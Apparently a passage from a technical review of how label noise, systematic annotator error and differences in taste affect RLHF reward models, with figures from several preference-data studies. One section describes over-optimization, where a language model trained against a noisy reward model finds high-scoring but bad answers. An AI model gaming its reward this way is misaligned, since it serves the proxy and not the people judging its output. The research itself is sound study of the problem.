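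Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, estimated how many of a classifier's errors were unavoidable because annotators disagreed. The study used GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 annotators per text. Each text's lowest possible error rate is one minus the share of its most common label. The estimated share of errors that were unavoidable ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on how Inoshita corrected for the small number of labels and for careless annotators. A share above 100% is impossible, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that the ceiling estimate is off. The only claim that held in every check was that at least about 33% of the errors were unavoidable. The numbers don't carry over to preference data because the task has more than two categories, but developers of reward models usually have even fewer labels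 per item.

Even five labels per pair leave a large upward bias in measured agreement. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated graphics, averages the majority share of five raters and presents the result, 74.1%, as the accuracy of a typical rater. But each rater counts toward the majority they are supposed to match, so five people tossing coins would score 69% on this measure. If all pairs were equally disputed, 74.1% would correspond to a true split of about 69 to 31, and no prediction could match a new rater's choice more than about 69% of the time.

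The paper also calls any model accuracy above 78% suspect. That seems too strict, because the model's target is the majority vote of five raters. If raters split 69 to 31 on every pair, a perfect predictor would match that majority about 82% of the time.

### Benchmarks with cleaner labels

Majority labels raise the maximum accuracy a reward model can reach because they depend less on which labelers happened to judge a comparison. If labelers split 84 to 16 on every pair, a model that always picks the more popular response matches a single label 84% of the time, the majority of three labels 93%, and the majority of five 97%. There is no gain on pairs where labelers are evenly split, because the majority is then as random as a single vote.

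When an item has only two labels, any disagreement is a tie. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a corpus in which the two experts labeling each item disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would decide the "majority" label for about half the items. A reward model's score would then depend partly on that rule.

Curation can raise the limit on accuracy much further. Benchmark designers can keep only pairs on which people strongly agree, or build pairs in which one output has a known flaw. Stiennon and colleagues chose between reward models using only the more confident labels, which they expected to match researchers 80% of the time. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the original about 97% of the time, but it matched individual labelers on only 62% to 71% of ordinary pairs. A reward model can therefore score 90% on a curated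 benchmark and 70% on everyday preference data.

However, clean labels do not guarantee high model accuracy. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which is unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name, tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark kept only labels given with strong confidence, leaving 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model in the August 2026 evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time.

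With 92 pairs, the standard error on that score is about five points, so the 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The bounds don't strictly apply to labels people revised after discussion, but disagreement among the researchers can't explain a score this far below their own. The model probably failed to capture something the researchers could see, like the simulated models that lacked a variable their annotators used.

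## Experiments on what reward models learn from disputed labels

Suppose labelers split 80 to 20 between two outputs. They may all prefer the same one, with some having clicked the wrong button. Some may have been swayed by an irrelevant feature, such as a confident tone. Or a fifth of them may really prefer the other output. A Bradley–Terry reward model trains only on the votes, so it learns the same score gap, about 1.39, in every case.

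### Noise, error and taste

Random label noise flips labels regardless of the outputs. If labelers would choose A 95% of the time and noise then flips 20% of the labels, A wins 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77% of the time. The best-fitting score gap falls from 2.94 to 1.21, but A still scores higher. With enough data, the order stays the same at any flip rate below 50%.

The noise still reduces precision and distorts reward gaps. On close comparisons, a 20% flip rate reduces the lean toward the better output to 0.6 of its original size, so a developer needs about 2.8 times as many labels for the same precision. Large reward gaps also shrink more than small ones. A 60% preference becomes 56%, which cuts its reward gap by about 40%, while the gap for the 95% preference shrinks by almost 60%. The reward model therefore underestimates how much worse a terrible output is than a mediocre one.

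Systematic label error can change which answer a reward model ranks first. Suppose 60% of annotators would choose the shorter of two answers if they read carefully, but a fifth of that 60% pick the longer one because it looks thorough. The shorter answer then wins only 48% of the time, so the reward model ranks it second. If a fifth of all labels were flipped at random instead, the shorter answer would still win 56% of the time and rank first. Collecting more labels averages out random flips, but it only reinforces a systematic error.

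Differences in taste pose another problem, because there may be no single correct ranking. Suppose 60% of labelers mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. If everyone always picks their favorite, A wins 60% of the time and gets the higher score. But if B's supporters value it three points more than A, and A's supporters value it only one point more than B, B is better on average by 0.6 points. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) uses the term "hidden context" for influences on a choice that are missing from the reward model's data, such as who made the choice.

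Inconsistent labelers can help here, because some of what looks like noise in their choices reflects how much they care. If people with weaker preferences choose less consistently, as Bradley–Terry assumes, A's supporters choose A about 73% of the time and B's supporters choose B about 95%. A then wins only 46% of comparisons, so B ranks first.

Asking the same labeler again can reveal random noise, but it can't separate taste from systematic error, because a person can make the same mistake every time. Separating the two requires an outside check, such as verifying the facts.

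### Training on noisy or disputed comparisons

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested how much disputed comparisons teach a reward model. They used OpenAI's summarization data, where some pairs have many labels. People split 11 to 11 on one pair, while all 22 agreed on another. From the pairs with more than one label, they built four training sets of 2,000 comparisons each. One had the highest agreement, one had the lowest, one covered the full spread of agreement, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 randomly chosen comparisons.

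The reward model trained on the low-agreement set was by far the least accurate, and the one trained on the full-spread set was the most accurate. Gooding and Mansoor also compared the reward models' scores with experts' ratings of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations between the scores and the ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
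|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Full spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The poor result for low agreement is unsurprising, because an 11-to-11 split has no majority to learn. The case against high agreement is weaker. Gooding and Mansoor warn that such data may teach superficial features, partly because a summarizer trained with the high-agreement reward model didn't improve on two of three measures of word overlap with reference summaries. But the same reward model tracked factual consistency best, and that isn't a superficial feature. They also note that the random sample resembled the full-spread set. Since the reward models trained on those two sets still differ greatly on consistency (0.69 and 0.35), differences of that size may be partly due to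 chance.

Some hard pairs are still worth keeping because, during reinforcement learning, the reward model has to rank answers from a single language model, and these are often close in quality. A training set of obvious cases contains few such pairs.

Removing doubtful labels doesn't reliably help. Stiennon and colleagues found no benefit from dropping low-confidence labels or the work of labelers with low agreement. This makes sense if most of the errors were random. A labeler who errs 30% of the time still usually picks the better output, so discarding their labels discards information.

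Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, replaced labels on a seven-point scale with random ones. Their reward model did as well with 25% of labels replaced as with none, and it still learned something useful at 50%. This test is milder than it sounds, because many random replacements still favor the originally preferred output or are ties. Replacing 25% of the labels reverses only about 11% of the full set.

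Noise seems to matter more once a language model trains against the reward model. Over-optimization occurs when the language model's reward-model score keeps rising while people's opinion of its answers falls. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *AlpacaFarm* by using language models as simulated labelers. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human labelers 65% of the time, about as often as two humans agreed (66%). But its labels were too consistent, and training on them gave a misleading picture of over-optimization.

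Dubois and colleagues built a pool of 13 simulated labelers, using different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of the labels at random. This reproduced the over-optimization they had found with human labels. Over-optimization was strongest with both the varied pool and the random flips, but the flips alone seemed to produce it.

This is consistent with the earlier result that random noise preserves the order, because that result assumes enough data for the flips to average out. Dubois and colleagues collected feedback on only about 10,000 prompts, so a large reward model could memorize individual wrong labels and give some bad answers high scores. Reinforcement learning then searches for high-scoring answers, including these bad ones. A reward model can therefore be fairly accurate on average and still be a poor target for optimization.

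### Inconsistency and error in real labels

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for raters who contradicted themselves in PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where someone had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

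PluriHarms examined three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording. A person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time, and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such answers don't reflect a preference. They classified 44 cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to an identical exchange. In 25 of them, the content gave people no real basis for an opinion, and in another 14, people seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. These counts cover only cases known to be inconsistent, so they don't show how common missing preferences are. The data are also ratings rather than comparisons. Someone whose use of the scale drifts from day to day might still always pick the same output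 in a comparison, so none of these percentages measures how often preference labels flip.

In PluriHarms, people who were less consistent rated prompts as less harmful, by about 13 points on average. When each prompt had few ratings, removing the least consistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency isn't random noise. But part of the pattern may come from the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the least consistent people would improve a reward model.

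Stiennon and colleagues found clearer evidence of systematic error in reward models. They had labelers edit summaries to improve them. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. This bias probably affected training too. Their larger RLHF model wrote longer summaries than the supervised model of the same size, and length explained about a third of the RLHF model's advantage in human ratings.

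The labelers may not have been at fault. Longer summaries usually cover more of the post, so people could reasonably have preferred them in the training data, and the reward model may then have learned to reward length itself. Cleaner labels alone wouldn't prevent a reward model from turning a valid preference into a systematic error in this way. By contrast, Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred broken links, so the labels themselves favored something useless.

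In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) tried to separate labeling mistakes from differences in taste in Anthropic's data. They compared each label with the choices of eight highly ranked reward models. The label conflicted with all eight models in 7% of comparisons and with five to seven of them in another 19%. Three people then reviewed 160 comparisons and explained their judgments. They could also mark both replies as good or both as bad.

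Plain mistakes accounted for 64% of the cases where the reviewers overruled a label that all eight reward models had also rejected, but only 2% of the cases where the reviewers disagreed with one another. Most of those disagreements came from different thresholds for "good enough" (37%), different criteria (29%), or questions with subjective answers, such as what to do on vacation (28%). The sample is small, but it suggests that most disagreement between careful people isn't caused by error.

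Automatic estimates of noise are much harder to interpret. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the program Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP.

These figures don't measure human disagreement. Pan and colleagues' method scores each reply separately, but Anthropic's labels record only which of two replies won. A bad reply can win against a worse one, and a program built on the assumption that winners are good may then flag a correct label. If 48% of SHP's labels were wrong, they would be barely more accurate than coin tosses, so it seems more likely that the program couldn't predict them.

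### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy makes some assumption about why people disagree. The table shows what each one does if it works as intended.

| Remedy | Random label noise | Systematic label error | Differences in taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of several labels | Reduces it | Reinforces it | Hides the minority |
| Soft labels (share of votes for each output) | Averages it out with enough votes | Leaves it in place | Keep the split, but not who holds which view |
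| Predicted variance | Mixes it with taste | Leaves it in place | Marks outputs that divide people |
| Graded labels | Help a little | Leave it in place | Record how strongly people feel |
| Noise-corrected loss | Corrects it if the flip rate is right | Corrects it only with a model of the cause | Treats the minority as mistaken |
| Cleaning with other models | Removes obvious mistakes | Removes errors that those models don't share | May discard or reverse minority views |

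Taking the majority of three labels would raise the 56% in the length example to 59% but lower the 48% to 47%. Majority labels also record a 2-to-1 vote the same way as a unanimous one. Soft labels keep that difference. If two of three people choose A, the reward model's target for A is 67%.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared majority labels with soft labels on four datasets with several votes per comparison. Soft labels led to smaller gaps in score, as expected. The effect on accuracy was mixed. With a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the MultiPref dataset, majority labels did better on the curated benchmark RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), while soft labels did better on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences (59.3% against 57.1%).

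Soft labels had a clearer advantage in calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual choices. On PPE-P, the model trained on majority labels had a mean squared error of 0.295, compared with 0.236 for soft labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, so the majority-label model was confident and wrong often enough to do worse than a constant guess. It also deteriorated quickly when Fang and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning, although the results were scored by another reward model rather than by people.

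A small gap in score still doesn't reveal whether two outputs are similarly good or one of them divides people. Some reward models therefore predict a mean score r and a spread s for each output. Under one common assumption, the probability that A beats B is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine these values, because doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

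Fang and colleagues solve this by also labeling whether each output clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 1, an output that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1. An output that clears the high bar just as often but the low bar only 69% of the time also has a mean of 1, but its spread is 2.

This raised accuracy on RewardBench to as much as 82.1% for the MultiPref model. On PPE-P, the new versions scored between 56.3% and 58.2%, lower than the simpler model with soft labels, but they scored higher than it when trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3. Because the extra labels came from other AI models, some of the gain may come from what those models had already learned about good answers, and the predicted spread may not match how much people disagree.

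*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a more flexible design that predicts a probability for every rating on a scale. It could represent an output that half of people love and half hate, whereas a single mean and spread would blur the two groups. The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9% to 7.4% over earlier reward models, but these gains don't show that the predicted ratings match a real division of opinion.

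Graded labels record the strength of preferences more directly. Afsharrad and colleagues trained reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Their method learns the score gap each grade represents, whereas earlier methods set these values by hand. Suppose the grades begin at gaps of 0.2, 1 and 2 in the example where 60% mildly prefer A and 40% strongly prefer B. The best-fitting scores then put B first, even though A gets more votes. The method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "significantly better".

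On RewardBench, the graded method made 282 errors, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley–Terry, and the average score gap in the wrong direction fell by 87%. The 87% probably overstates the benefit, because the method penalizes large thresholds, which tends to keep all of its scores small. Afsharrad and colleagues also found that shifting labels by one grade did little harm. But the shift did not depend on the content of the outputs, so the test provides little evidence about errors that do, such as a bias toward length.

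Noise-corrected losses are meant to undo the effect of flipped labels. If the flip rate is 20% and the reward model predicts that A wins 95% of the time, the loss converts this to 77% before comparing it with the labels. The reward model can then learn the original gap of 2.94. But if annotators split 80 to 20 because their tastes differ, the same correction treats the whole minority as noise. The best-fitting gap then becomes infinite, as if everyone preferred A.

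Other methods ignore labels that look wrong. Pan and colleagues' method compares each label with those of similar examples and leaves out the ones that fit worst. They flipped labels in three datasets and tested against the original labels. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error was 0.083 with ordinary training, 0.080 with a standard noise correction, and 0.063 with their method. These tests show that the method can recover from errors the researchers added, but, as they acknowledge, it may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern. For example, if most labels favor longer answers, the method could leave out a correct label that favors a shorter one.

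Based on their analysis of Anthropic's data, Yeh and colleagues reversed labels that all eight reward models rejected, removed harmlessness comparisons where most of the eight rejected the label, and kept the rest. They then trained a language model on the cleaned data with a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4o judged its answers better than or tied with those of a model trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

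Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each model was tested on a different set, and the second set had been cleaned too. If the original model had agreed with the eight reward models on the 7% of labels they all contradicted, reversing those labels would have raised its accuracy to about 79% without retraining. This kind of cleaning also replaces people's judgments with those of other models. If those models also score longer answers higher, the bias will remain and the labels will look more reliable.
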